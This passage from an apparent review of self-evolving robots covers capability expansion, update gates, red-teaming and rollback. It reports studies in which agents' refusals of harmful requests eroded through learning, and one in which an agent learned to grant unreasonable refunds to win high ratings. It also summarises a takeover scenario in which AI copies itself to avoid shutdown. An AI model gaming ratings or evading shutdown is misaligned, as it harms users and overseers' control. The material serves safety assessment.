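or 14 mm, and the tip of the 0.4 m stick misses by 21 mm. If a new gripper is 3 cm longer than the old one, the robot may press 3 cm too far into whatever it touches. If it is half a kilogram heavier, it pulls the arm down with an extra 5 N. Some arms detect collisions by comparing the load on the motors with the expected load, so they could mistake this weight for contact. A technician who makes the detector less sensitive to stop the false alarms also makes it slower to notice a person.

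An incorrect body model also undermines other safety checks. If engineers test an update in a simulator that still has the old gripper, the simulation doesn't match the current robot. Nguyen and colleagues find that current safeguards largely overlook changes to the body. For a robot with a replaced gripper, they suggest allowing only small corrections to how it grasps at first, and larger ones as the robot gathers experience and its predictions become more certain.

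Feng and colleagues distinguish between correcting the software's model of a robot's body and changing the body itself. The model needs correcting when the robot's measured state differs from what the software expected, and the body needs changing when no software change would be enough for the task. Either can give the robot new abilities. A wider gripper could hold the bowls that Leet and colleagues' robot had to pinch by the rim. Recalibration might remove the 14 mm error that had always stopped the supply-room robot from getting a key into the medicine cabinet.

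A good base model can hide a fault in a robot's body by correcting for it. Zhang and colleagues took eight pick-up tasks that Astra had solved and shifted every movement by a random distance, 10 cm on average. Astra still solved three of them, and it solved four when the team reversed the direction of the coordinate axes. In some of these attempts, it used the gripper's actual position to correct the next movement. The first movement still went to the wrong place, where it could injure someone. A supply-room robot with the same fault might keep delivering gloves for weeks before anyone checked its calibration.

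### All the routes compared

A robot can gain abilities by several routes at once, as when one overnight download contains both a new base model and a skill that another robot learned through practice. The traces in the table depend on what the manufacturer and the owner choose to log. For digital tools and changes to the body, the best evidence is often in the records of the building or the repair workshop rather than in the robot.

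| Route | What changes | Who or what starts it | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | The policy, or a small add-on to it | The robot, or a person who sets the tasks | New policy version; practice attempts and their scores |
| Skills written as code | Programs, written guidance or the skill library | A coding agent, usually working on a person's request | Edited files that people can read; records of test runs |
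| Physical tools | The object in the gripper; the software may stay the same | The robot's planner, or someone who leaves an object within reach | Camera images and gripper readings; sometimes a plan that names the tool |
| Digital tools | Which outside systems accept the robot's commands | An administrator who grants access | Account permissions; command logs in the outside system |
| Fleet sharing | The policy or skill library on many robots | The manufacturer, using one or more robots' experience | Download record; the original attempts may be stored elsewhere |
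| Third-party skills | A package in the skill library | The owner or operator who installs it | Installation record; file hashes, if the supplier provides them |
| New base model | The model behind the policy, planner or code writer | The manufacturer or the model's supplier | Model version, if the supplier reports it |
| Changes to the body | Gripper, joints, sensors or calibration | A technician, or ordinary wear | Repair and calibration records; growing gaps between commanded and measured positions |

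## How a new ability becomes a hazard

An untested ability gained by any of these routes does harm only if something prompts the robot to use it, such as a nurse's request or a step in the robot's own plan, and the setting makes that use dangerous. The safeguards on the robot and in the building must also fail to stop it, which is likely if nobody designed them with that ability in mind.

For an ability that the robot already has, the expected number of harmful events per day is

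$$H = n \times p_{\text{danger}} \times p_{\text{miss}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times a day that the robot uses the ability, $p_{\text{danger}}$ is the share of those uses that happen in a dangerous setting, and $p_{\text{miss}}$ is the share of dangerous uses that no safeguard stops. Suppose the supply-room robot learns to top up cleaning bottles and does so 10 times a day, and one bottle in 500 contains a residue that reacts with the new liquid. Without a safeguard, $H = 10 \times 1/500 = 0.02$ harmful events a day, or about seven a year. A safeguard that stops nine in ten of the dangerous uses reduces this to less than one a year.

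Before the robot learned to pour, $n$ was zero, and the hospital may have relied on that without writing it down. For example, bleach and descaler can safely be stored on the same shelf if the only robot in the room can't open them.

### Two harmless skills and one dangerous bottle

Suppose the robot has learned to open bottles that stand in a holder. It has also received a pouring skill from another robot, which learned it by filling water jugs. Assessors have since tested both skills, and each has passed 300 trials without a spill.

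An employee then asks the robot to make room on a shelf by combining half-empty bottles of cleaner. The robot opens a bottle of bleach and a bottle of acidic descaler, and pours one into the other. Bleach and acid release chlorine gas, which can injure the lungs of anyone in the room. The robot's checks might record the following:

| Check | What it measures | Result during the mixing |
|---|---|---|
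| Speed limit | Speed of the gripper | 0.2 m/s, with 0.5 m/s allowed |
| Force limit | Force at the wrist | 12 N, with 50 N allowed |
| Collision detector | Unexpected load on the motors | None |
| Distance monitor | Distance to the nearest person | 2 m, with 1 m required |
| Success detector | Pictures before and after | One bottle where there were two, so a success |

All of these checks could be working perfectly and still not detect the danger, because they measure movement and the position of objects, while the danger comes from a chemical reaction. The success detector records a success, so the robot may also store the whole sequence as a skill for tidying shelves.

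More pouring trials with water would not have revealed the hazard, because it depends on which two products are mixed. Twelve cleaning products form $12 \times 11/2 = 66$ pairs, and a thirteenth adds 12 more. Suppliers' safety sheets list the materials a product must not touch, so software could look up each pair before the robot pours. The lookup works only if the robot identifies both products correctly, and a label may be wrong if someone has refilled the bottle.

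The hospital could also keep bleach and acids in separate rooms. This would lower $p_{\text{danger}}$ even if nobody knew what the robot had learned, whereas a rule about pouring helps only once someone knows the robot can pour.

### Software agents that become less safe as they learn

A planner that recognised the danger could have refused the employee's request. But Shuai Shao's team found in *Your Agent May Misevolve* that learning can weaken an agent's tendency to refuse. The team tested software agents that changed their own model, memory, tools or workflow (the order in which they carry out steps).

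| Route | How the agent changed | Result | With a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained itself on tasks it had generated | Safety scores fell for every model | Safe answers rose from 59.5% to 62.75% for one model |
| Memory | Saved strategies from three rounds of coding tasks | Refusals of harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% | Refusals recovered to 66.9% |
| Its own tools | Wrote a tool for one task and could reuse it in the next | 65.5% of the second tasks were unsafe, on average across eight models | Not tested |
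| Tools from the internet | Considered 371 samples of software with hidden malicious code | The most cautious of six models refused 7.28% | The same model refused 69.0% |
| Workflow | Reorganised its steps over 20 rounds to get better at coding | Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% | Refusals recovered to 13.1% |

The two tool results are rates of unsafe behaviour with no earlier level for comparison, while the other three results measure a change. Most of the remedies were short instructions, such as telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules. They helped, but none brought an agent back to its original level of safety.

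The decline can be gradual or sudden. In a model that trained itself for 200 steps, safety fell fairly steadily. In a simulated customer service job, an agent with a memory was stable for more than 50 rounds, then became much less safe by round 60. It had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. If a robot's memory can change its behaviour this quickly, a monthly safety test could miss the change for weeks.

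The workflow result shows how a change can look harmless to a reviewer. The improved workflow produced three answers and picked the best one. But for harmful requests, the selection step sometimes picked the most detailed answer, which was also the most harmful. A robot's planner with the same kind of selection step might pick a thorough plan for combining chemicals over a short refusal.

### What harmless household experience does

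The agents in the memory test by Shao's team became less safe after learning only from ordinary coding tasks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with household tasks in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave seven language models lessons from 269 harmless tasks in a simulated home, without retraining them, then tested them on 269 hazardous instructions.

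The average share of hazardous instructions that the agents carried out rose from 22.5% to 30.2%. It rose for all seven models, by 3.3 to 11.9 percentage points. When agents kept adding lessons as they worked, the share rose early and stayed high.

One instruction was to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. The agent's memory contained general advice, sensible for most chores, about activating important components, finding and moving objects, and breaking a task into steps. The agent referred to each piece of advice and then planned to put the lit candle in the cabinet.

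To check whether longer prompts alone could explain the change, the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of about the same length. GPT-4o carried out 21.2% of the hazardous instructions without lessons, 27.9% with them and 23.4% with the extra text. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 24.5%, 32.3% and 24.5%. So the content of the lessons accounts for most or all of the rise in these two models.

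People also reviewed the cases in which an agent's response changed from safe to unsafe. In most of them, the lessons had encouraged the agent to act, either by teaching steps that are dangerous only in some settings or by teaching general routines such as opening something and placing an object inside. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the lessons had mainly helped the agent produce a plan in a usable format. Those agents had been safe partly because they were bad at the task, just as the supply-room robot was safe near bleach because it couldn't open the bottle.

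Zhao and colleagues also tried adding memories of refusing harmful tasks. The agents then carried out fewer dangerous instructions but completed fewer harmless tasks too. A hospital might soon remove such a fix if its robot began refusing to fetch disinfectant.

### Unsafe steps inside useful skills

An agent can also save a harmful procedure and repeat it when someone makes an ordinary request. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to write a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save it as the standard set-up. In a later session, someone asks only for the standard set-up, and the agent leaks the files again.

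An unsafe procedure can cause harm in a later task only if the agent saves it, retrieves it for that task and follows it. Researchers tested 21 combinations of software agents and skill-saving methods, all using the same language model. Each agent worked through alternating blocks of harmful and related harmless tasks. The researchers then cleared everything except the agent's skill library and gave it three harmless tasks. All 21 combinations had saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved one for the final tasks, and 15 caused harm during those tasks.

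Replacing the harmful tasks with harmless ones reduced the average rate of harm in the final tasks from 13.1% to 1.5%. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' results because they tested agents on hazardous instructions. Harmless experience seems to make an agent more likely to obey a dangerous request, but agents mostly need harmful experience before they cause harm on an ordinary request.

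The supply-room robot could learn something harmful without anyone intending it. The employee wanted a tidy shelf, and the success detector marked the result as a success. The robot may now have a stored skill for mixing bleach and acid, which it would use the next time someone asked for a tidy shelf.

Automatic checks at the saving and retrieval steps can interrupt this process. When Mao and colleagues used both checks on one agent, the share of final tasks in which it caused harm fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share it completed also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. A version designed to preserve useful steps completed 52.0% of the tasks and caused harm in 5.3%.

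### How far the results carry over to robots

All three studies tested software agents, so none of them shows a physical robot becoming less safe through its own learning. Zhao and colleagues' household tasks are the closest to robotics, but they took place in a simulator, where lighting a candle is a single command. The two studies that compared several language models used models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may be quite different for current ones.

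Nguyen and colleagues map the four software routes onto the parts of a robot. The model corresponds to the robot's policy and perception, memory to the robot's memory, and tools and workflow to its planning and the way it calls stored skills. None of the software studies covers drift in a robot's body.

The evidence probably applies best to planners and code writers, because these are often language models of the same kind. ASPIRE and EmbodiSkill, for example, feed saved lessons back into a frozen model much as Zhao and colleagues' agents did. The evidence applies less well to a policy that only turns camera images into movements, because such a policy may never have had any refusals to lose.

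A robot that accepts a dangerous instruction may still fail to carry it out. Suppose a robot's planner accepts 22.5% of hazardous instructions and its arm completes half of those. About 11% of hazardous instructions would then end in a completed dangerous task. If saved lessons raise the acceptance rate to 30.2% and practice raises the completion rate to 70%, that share nearly doubles, to about 21%, although each change might look acceptable to the team that measured it. Failed attempts can also be dangerous, since a robot that drops a lit candle may start a fire sooner than one that puts it in a cabinet.

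Most of the software results concern refusals, so they are evidence of misalignment more than of capability expansion. The two risks make each other worse. A robot that obeys every request can do limited damage if it can only move sealed boxes, and a robot that can mix chemicals is safer if it reliably refuses dangerous requests.

### Robot incidents and their causes

Nguyen and colleagues say the risk of harmful self-change is not merely theoretical, but the evidence they cite is a study of software by Shao's team. The hardware damage in Zhang and colleagues' trials came from a general-purpose model controlling the arms directly. Neither case involved an injury caused by a skill that a robot taught itself.

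Investigators would need unusually good records to attribute a robot accident from 2025 or 2026 to a self-acquired skill. They would have to know which skill was running, when the robot acquired it, and whether the approved version of the robot could already do the same thing. Knowing only that a robot spilled a chemical, they could not tell whether the cause was an old skill, a new one, a worn gripper or a person steering the robot remotely. A low count of accidents linked to self-acquired skills would therefore be weak evidence of safety, particularly while few robots learn after delivery.

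### From one injury to a whole fleet

The damage one robot can do depends mostly on what it can reach. A robot that folds towels could knock someone over, while one that can reach bleach, a stove or medicine could poison someone, start a fire or give a fatal dose. An assessor can estimate the worst outcome from what is in the room without knowing exactly which skills the robot will learn.

Sharing a skill across a fleet also spreads its faults. If 500 bottle-filling robots each caused 0.02 harmful events a day, they would cause about 30 in the three days the manufacturer might take to react. However, the manufacturer can remove a shared fault from every robot at once. If the robots had each learned to pour separately, their faults might differ, and correcting one robot's fault might not help the others.

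Owners and employees can also misuse a new ability. Someone who wants to hurt a colleague could already mix the chemicals by hand, but a robot would let that person be elsewhere at the time. Assessors may have found little risk of misuse in the original 20 skills, but that conclusion no longer holds once the robot can open bottles. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that months of harmless work could also make the robot's planner more compliant.

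Misuse can persist after the person responsible has left. In Mao and colleagues' tests, the attacker supplied the harmful tasks but did not control the final ones, which were ordinary requests. Li and colleagues list repeated unsafe behaviour among the dangers of a corrupted robot memory. A dismissed employee could teach the supply-room robot a bad procedure under a harmless name, and the robot might use it months later for someone else.

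The potential damage is much larger in a laboratory or a water treatment plant. If a robot there learns to turn a stiff valve, the danger depends on what the valve controls. The robot's force and speed readings don't show that, so the new skill might look like ordinary progress in manipulation.

### The dispute over catastrophic outcomes

Some researchers argue that AI could cause harm on a much larger scale, including human extinction. Zhao and colleagues cite one such argument as background to their own work. It comes from *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published in *Science* in 2024. The argument begins with companies competing to build AI systems that can act and pursue goals on their own, although nobody knows how to make sure that such systems have the intended goals. A system with the wrong goals could gain people's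 trust, acquire money and computing power, and copy itself to other computers to avoid being shut down. It might eventually use weapons, or people might hand over so much control that they could not take it back.

Most of this argument holds without robots, because the system could work through computer networks and the people it persuades or pays. Self-evolving robots would matter mainly by replacing those people in physical work, such as running a laboratory or maintaining power supplies. Capability expansion would make that replacement harder to notice, because a robot approved for carrying vials might gradually learn the rest of a technician's job.

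A person could also start a catastrophe by using a laboratory robot to make a dangerous chemical or biological agent, as Leet and colleagues fear. The person would need the intent to cause harm, a robot with enough laboratory skill, suitable materials, and a way to release the product. Because the robot could be obedient throughout, this scenario requires less speculation about an AI system's goals, though each step is still difficult.

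The main reason for doubt is that today's robots are limited. They are unreliable, and even the best model in Leet and colleagues' tests scored below 50% on six fairly simple tasks. They can also be slow. One robot took minutes to turn one face of a Rubik's Cube. There are few general-purpose robots, and they need charging or a power cable. Their parts wear out and overheat, and people can usually stop one by cutting its power.

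Long tasks make the unreliability worse. If a procedure has 20 steps and the robot completes each with a probability of 90%, it finishes the whole procedure with a probability of

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

If the robot can retry each failed step once, its chance of completing each step rises to 99% and its chance of completing the whole task rises to about 82%. Retries therefore partly answer the objection, but they work best when the robot can repeat a failed step, as in stacking bowls, and don't help after it has dropped a vial and spilled the contents.

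These limits make it very unlikely that robots in 2026 could take over physical infrastructure, or even keep themselves running without people. They are less reassuring about laboratories, where a robot at a bench doesn't need legs, a battery or many other robots, and someone with bad intentions might accept dozens of failures for one success. The record score in Leet and colleagues' tests has also risen rapidly, which suggests that the limits are changing quickly. An assessor can reasonably concentrate on injuries and faults that spread through a fleet when a robot works in a supply room, but low reliability is a poor reason not to examine a new ability in a robot with access to pathogens, toxic chemicals or critical controls.

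## Testing and approving an update before it takes effect

An update is any lasting change to a robot's policy, skills, memory, planning, tools or model of its own body. An owner can handle updates in four ways: block them all, accept only versions that people have reviewed, allow changes within set bounds, or let the robot learn freely.

Freezing the software keeps it identical to the version the assessors tested, but the robot then can't adjust when the hospital moves a shelf or buys gloves in a different box. A frozen robot can still end up operating outside the conditions it was tested under, because its gripper pads wear down and an administrator can give it access to the lifts.

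Reviewing updates before release takes time. Testing five new skills at 300 trials each takes 50 robot-hours, not counting tests of the skills in sequence. Review also delays repairs, so a robot that squeezes bottles too hard will keep doing so until a corrected version passes.

With bounded changes, the robot can make small corrections without approval, such as moving the zero position of a joint by up to one degree. The bounds have to apply to the total change since the approved version. If they applied only to each update, and each update could make the arm 5% faster, ten updates could make it $1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$ times as fast without breaking the rule.

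Free learning needs no reviewers, and the robot can use each improvement immediately. But the recorded tests cover less and less of what the robot does. The remaining protection comes from limits on its movements, which would not have stopped the supply-room robot from mixing bleach and descaler.

A hospital would probably combine these policies. It could lock the functions that protect people, let the robot recalibrate itself within bounds, and require every new skill and base model to pass an update gate, a check made before an update can control the robot. Assessors identify what is new, repeat old tests, and try the update in simulation. If the results are good, they run it alongside the working version, activate it in stages, and keep a way to reverse it.

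### Finding what an update adds

Nguyen and colleagues point out that changes to a robot are easier to audit when they are stored outside the model's weights, for example in a reward written as code or in a small add-on. If the robot has a new program for opening bottles, assessors can find it by comparing the old and new files, but if it learned to open bottles through practice, the comparison shows only that millions of numbers have changed. The assessors then have to compare behaviour by giving both versions of the robot the same instructions.

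The assessors could start with a grid of objects and actions. If the supply room holds 30 kinds of object and they can think of 12 actions, such as opening, tipping, cutting and throwing, the grid has 360 pairs. Ten two-minute attempts at each pair would take 120 robot-hours, so it makes sense to run the grid in simulation and repeat only the surprising results on a real robot, with water in the bottles. Any pair that the new version attempts but version 1.0 didn't is a possible capability expansion.

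A language model can choose what to try next. *SkillHarness* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search for software agents that operate a computer through its screen. The system sorts tasks into nine families, such as creating, editing and deleting. It uses keywords to estimate which families the agent's skill library already covers, then writes new goals, mostly for the neglected ones. The search is meant to help the agent learn more skills, but an assessor could run a similar one on a copy of a robot to find out what it can already do. It would still miss any ability outside the families.

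Nguyen and colleagues have also automated the search for weaknesses in robots. Their system, Sentinel-VLA, looks for situations that its policy handles badly and collects practice data there without human labels. It gathered 2.6 million steps of experience across 44 tasks and improved real-world success by more than 30% over a strong competing policy. An assessor would be more interested in situations that the policy handles unexpectedly well.

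Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or do harm. With a robot that follows instructions, the red team can vary the wording, since "make room on this shelf" may lead to a different plan from "combine the half-empty bottles". Embodied Red Teaming and Q-DIG apply red-teaming to robot policies. In a typical automated version, a language model writes instructions for a scene, the robot tries them in simulation, and the software keeps the ones that went wrong and writes variations on them. If the software keeps only the worst failures, it tends to find the same weakness through many different wordings, so it should also reward variety.

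Red teams mostly report the tasks a robot fails, but capability expansion often appears as a new success, so assessors also need the log of successes. Even then, a search can confirm that an ability exists but not that it is absent. A robot that failed to open a bottle in ten attempts may have needed a different bottle or instruction.

### Choosing which old tests to repeat

Repeating every test after every update would be safest, but it would take the hospital robot's assessors 200 robot-hours each time. They can save some of that by working out which tests a change could affect:

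| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New policy weights or a new base model | All of them, because practice on one task can alter performance on others |
| New entry in the skill library | Every task for which the planner might now choose the new skill |
| New gripper or calibration | Every task that involves contact, force or reach |
| New account permission | Every command that the robot can now send, and every task that might lead it to send one |

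A new library entry needs testing even if nobody has edited the old skills. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, success on some tasks fell sharply when only the library had grown.

The assessors should also repeat the tests of protective behaviour after any change that could alter the robot's movements. For example, if the robot used to pause when someone reached for the same shelf, they should test whether it still pauses when someone does so.

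A learning system must not see the test cases in advance. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai and colleagues had coding agents write robot skills and found that the agents read one another's work when nothing prevented it. The researchers therefore isolated the agents and hid some of the table layouts from them. A manufacturer could do the same by keeping a few rooms and objects out of its robots' training and using new ones for each release.

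### Why a world model is a weak judge of new behaviour

An update that passes the old tests can go to simulation, where a spill harms nobody. The simulator may be a world model. If its training recordings contain thousands of grasps but no robot unscrewing a cap, the world model has to extrapolate from whatever recordings look most similar. Its video can look convincing and still be wrong. As Nguyen and colleagues note, such an error may produce no failure signal in the real world, so a bad update can score well and reach the robot. Capability expansion makes this more likely, because a new ability often involves behaviour that is rare or absent in the recordings.

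Optimisation adds to the problem. Suppose a robot tries 1,000 movements in its world model, and none of them would open the bottle in reality. The world model correctly rejects 990 and wrongly scores 10 as successes. It is 99% accurate, but the robot will still choose one of the 10 errors because they have the highest scores. Checking the update with the same world model would repeat the mistake. Nguyen and colleagues describe systems in which one model both generates the experience and evaluates the behaviour. For those systems, the gate needs a separate evaluator.

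Engineers can train several models and treat disagreement between them as a sign that a situation is unfamiliar. The gate could require a physical test whenever the models disagree. But uncertainty is hard to estimate accurately for large models, and models that learned from the same recordings may agree on the same wrong answer. They may also all leave out something the recordings never showed. For example, a generated video of bleach running into descaler could show the liquids moving correctly but leave out the gas.

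### A full upgrade procedure on a simulated arm

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built a procedure for handling updates, from registration to rollback (the return to an earlier approved version). Each skill is a separate module with a written description of its inputs, permissions and recovery steps. A new version of a module must pass four checks.

The interface check compares the inputs, outputs and requirements of the two versions to see whether the robot's planner can still call the skill. The policy check estimates what fraction of the skill's possible actions the operator's rules cover, and looks at whether the skill needs new permissions. "Policy" here means those rules, not the learned program that moves the robot. The behaviour check compares averages from trial runs, including success, time taken, retries, rule violations and anomalies. The recovery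 check covers whether the robot can still stop safely, use a fallback and return to the old version.

Qin and colleagues give an example of why checking only success and force limits isn't enough. A new version of a grasping skill squeezes 40% harder and skips a step that lines up the gripper. It succeeds more often, and every movement stays within the force limit. But the anomaly rate rises from 5% to 18%, and the procedure for returning to the old version relies on the skipped step. The behaviour and recovery checks would catch both problems.

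An update that passes goes to a sandbox, an isolated simulation with added noise, delays and missing tools. The new version then goes through a shadow run, where it receives the same inputs as the working version and computes its actions but doesn't move the robot. After that, the update takes control provisionally, while software monitors it for problems and can restore the old version.

The researchers tested this on a simulated arm with three skills: grasping, aligning and placing objects. For each skill they wrote six useful updates and eight faulty ones. The faults included incompatible inputs, excessive permissions, rougher behaviour and weaker recovery. The main comparison covered six rounds of upgrades and 15 seeds, which are random settings that vary conditions such as object positions. These are the final-round averages:

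| Measure | Never upgraded | Upgraded without checks | Upgraded with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success: share of tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations: share of activated updates that led to unsafe behaviour | 0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Rule violations: share of runs that broke a rule or nearly did | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The checks prevented every unsafe activation but also most of the improvement. Upgrading without checks raised average task success by 7.4 percentage points over never upgrading, while upgrading with checks raised it by 1.9. Qin and colleagues say the checked upgrades kept most of the benefit, but these averages don't support that. The difference between the two kinds of upgrade was not statistically significant, so its true size is uncertain.

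The 60% mostly reflects how many faults the researchers planted, and is not an estimate of how often a robot's own updates would be unsafe. Its standard deviation was 49 points, which is what nine runs at 100% and six at 0% would give. Eight of the 14 updates for each skill (57%) were faulty, so a robot that accepts every update should end up with an unsafe one a little over half the time.

### What each stage caught

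In a separate screening test, the four checks stopped 18 of 24 faulty updates and accepted all 18 useful ones. The six faulty updates that got through had small faults, and later stages caught them, according to Qin and colleagues. One raised the anomaly rate by 4 percentage points, just under the 5 points that would have triggered the check. The detection rate depended heavily on the thresholds. It fell from 75% to 37.5% when the researchers loosened them by 10%, and rose to 100% when they tightened them by the same amount.

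The sandbox found 60% of the regressions (ways the new version was worse than the old) that the two trial stages detected, and the shadow run found the other 40%. Only the shadow run found unstable retrying, which appeared under live timing. These percentages cover only detected regressions, so they don't show how many both stages missed.

The researchers activated updates and then disturbed the robot with sensor noise, slower motors, unfamiliar object positions, or all three. They counted a rollback as successful if it restored the robot to a safe, working state. The success rate was 79.8% in the paper's abstract and 79.6% in its results table. About one rollback in five therefore failed, on a simulated arm whose state the software can restore instantly. A real arm might be holding an open bottle when it is told to roll back. The shadow and rollback results also come from only five seeds.

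Qin and colleagues used the logs of complete runs to estimate what would happen without some of the stages. Unsafe activations would rise from 0% to 6.2% without the shadow run, and to 16.7% if only the interface and policy checks remained. Without the recovery check, the rollback success rate would fall to 58.3%. When the team reran two of these variants in full, the results differed from the estimates by less than two percentage points.

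The paper also tests three sets of rules, for simulation, real robots and workplaces shared with people. The procedure stopped every faulty update under all three, so the reported "false accept rate" of 54.4% under the loosest rules and 64.4% under the strictest can't be the share of faulty updates accepted. The paper's explanation, that stricter rules reject more updates, suggests that the rate is the share of useful updates rejected. If so, the checks rejected more than half of the useful updates, although the screening test had rejected none. An operator would soon be tempted to loosen checks that strict.

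A simulation run by a framework's own designers can show that the parts work together and that different stages catch different faults, but not how well they catch unanticipated faults, because the same people defined the checks and planted the faults. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this and name a trial on a real robot as a priority. The experiment also didn't test whether the procedure would detect a new kind of skill, since every update was a new version of grasping, aligning or placing. The permissions check comes closest to detecting one, but a robot can learn to open bottles without needing any new permission.

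The procedure builds on the same group's earlier paper, *Learning Without Losing Identity* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), in which a robot's planner stayed fixed and only its skill modules changed. Over 20 rounds in simulation, success on six tasks rose from 32.4% to 91.3%, without a safety violation. That system's gate was simpler, since a new version only had to reach a minimum score on tasks held back from training. The safety rules, such as limits on force, speed and workspace, didn't change. Fixed rules are harder for a learning robot to weaken, but they can't cover a hazard that appears only with a new skill. For example, one of the six tasks was pouring, and a force limit is the same whatever is in the container.

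### Shadow runs, staged activation and rollback at work

Shadow runs suit new versions of old skills better than new skills. When both versions are fetching gloves, software can compare their proposed movements at every moment. But the camera shows only the results of the working version's actions. If the new version would have opened a bottle, the bottle stays closed, and nobody learns what the new version would have done next. Qin and colleagues let the new version continue in a parallel simulator, so the result again depends on the simulator. Assessors will learn more about a new skill by testing it on a real robot in a closed room.

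Companies that run websites often give a new version to a small share of visitors first, and a robot manufacturer can do the same with part of a fleet. Suppose 500 robots each use a new skill 20 times a day, and one use in 1,000 is unsafe. If the manufacturer activates the skill on all of them, it should expect 10 unsafe events a day. If it starts with five robots, they will use the skill 1,000 times in ten days, with one unsafe event expected and about a 63% chance of at least one. The manufacturer might find the fault after one event instead of 100. It might also see none and expand too soon, so the first group should be large enough, and the trial long enough, to have a good chance of revealing unsafe events at the lowest rate that matters. The group should also include robots with worn grippers and robots in crowded rooms, because ten days without an unsafe event in a tidy storeroom would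 be weak evidence that the skill is safe in a busy ward.

To be able to undo an update, the owner needs more than a copy of the old policy. Restoring the policy doesn't remove a harmful procedure from the robot's memory, and the old policy may depend on the old gripper. A complete backup therefore also includes the skill library, memory, permissions and calibration, along with a record of the hardware they belong to. The owner should practise the rollback before it is needed, with the robot in the middle of a task. Qin and colleagues' system can also move an update back to the sandbox or restrict it to safer settings, which is useful when the update works well in an empty room but not beside people.

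### Five layers of defence

Nguyen and colleagues organise the defences for self-evolving humanoids into five layers, with the cheaper checks first:

| Layer | What it does | Would it catch a new bottle-opening skill? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust region | Limits how far one update can change the robot | Only if the skill requires a large change |
| Verification gate | Tries the update in a simulator or world model | Only if someone simulates bottles and the simulator is right about them |
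| Monotonicity | Blocks any loss in a protected list of safety-critical abilities | No, because nothing on the list gets worse |
| Alignment check | Compares the robot's goals with what the operator and user want | No, if someone asked for the bottle to be opened |
| Human envelope | Lets people pause learning, restore an old version and lock components | Only if someone notices the skill |

The robot might need only a slightly stronger twist of the wrist to open the bottle, so the size of a change doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous it is. The trust region is still useful because a small change is easier to examine and reverse. Nguyen and colleagues also include in this category methods in which a readable, physics-based component controls part of the movement. In one case, a simple planner generated footholds, a learned program adjusted them, and a Unitree humanoid crossed a 20 cm wide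 beam 20 times without failing.

The monotonicity layer is still a proposal, and applying it would require judgment, because a robot with a new arm has to forget some of what it knew about the old one. The assessors would need to protect an outcome, such as stopping before the arm touches a person, and let the robot relearn how to achieve it.

The human envelope is the only layer still available after an update takes effect, but it works only if the people involved have time to use it. A reviewer who receives 50 updates a day and approves each after a minute adds very little protection.

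None of the five layers requires a list of new abilities. An assessor could add this requirement by making the gate hold any update if the ability search finds an ability missing from the test record. The search would have to run early because its results determine what the simulator needs to contain.

### Four measures and the ability they miss

Nguyen and colleagues also propose four measures of how a self-evolving robot changes over time. They define them over successive versions of the robot, starting from a disturbance such as a move to another room. In slightly simplified notation, let $u_{\text{pre}}$ be the average score before the move and $u_\delta$ the score $\delta$ versions after the first one in the new room. The number of versions the robot needs to recover is

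$$\Delta = \min\{\delta : u_\delta \ge (1-\epsilon)\,u_{\text{pre}}\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the shortfall that still counts as recovered. The adaptation rate and the transient cost, which is the performance lost along the way, are

$$\eta = \frac{1}{\Delta}, \qquad A = \sum_{\delta=0}^{\Delta}(u_{\text{pre}} - u_\delta)$$

The forgetting rate $\varphi$ is the drop from the robot's best past score on a skill to its current score, averaged over the skills it had mastered. The safety-regression rate $\sigma$ is the share of versions that broke the limits set for them.

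Suppose the supply-room robot succeeded at 90% of its tasks before a move. In the new room, its successive versions succeed at 60%, 75%, 84% and 88%. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the robot has recovered when it reaches 85.5%, so $\Delta = 3$ and $\eta = 1/3$. The transient cost is

$$A = 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.53$$

If the robot had mastered three skills, and their success rates are now 0, 6 and 6 points below their best, then $\varphi = 4$ points. If one of ten versions broke a limit, $\sigma = 0.1$.

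Now suppose the last version also learned to open bottles. None of the four measures counts this new ability. The forgetting rate doesn't change, because opening bottles was not among the mastered skills. The safety-regression rate changes only if someone has already set a limit on opening bottles. If the new skill lets the robot complete more tasks, the average score rises, so the robot may seem to adapt faster and at a lower cost.

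The measure they leave out is simple to write down. With $N_\tau$ as the set of abilities that have no entry in the test record, it is the number of abilities in $N_\tau$ that were not in $N_0$, the set at delivery:

$$g_\tau = |N_\tau \setminus N_0|$$

Subtracting one set's size from the other's would be misleading, because a robot that gained three untested abilities and lost three would score zero. In practice, nobody can list $N_\tau$ completely, so $g_\tau$ has to come from a fixed search such as the grid of 360 pairs. If version 1.0 attempted 40 untested pairs and the current version attempts those and six more, $g_\tau$ is at least 6. Folding a cloth and opening bleach each add one to the count, so it shows an assessor where to look, but someone still has to judge the danger.

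### Proving that a skill obeys a rule

Formal verification checks every case in a mathematical model of a skill, while trials only sample the skill's behaviour. Suppose a pouring program depends on three facts: whether the gripper holds a bottle, whether the cap is off, and whether the target container is empty. There are $2^3 = 8$ situations, and a computer can check all of them, and every step between them, to prove that the program never pours into a container recorded as non-empty. With 20 such facts there are about a million situations, which is still manageable. A manufacturer can repeat the proof automatically whenever a coding agent edits the skill, so the method suits programs that change often. Bai and colleagues mention VASO, which aims to produce formally verifiable skills, among the projects in which robot skills evolve.

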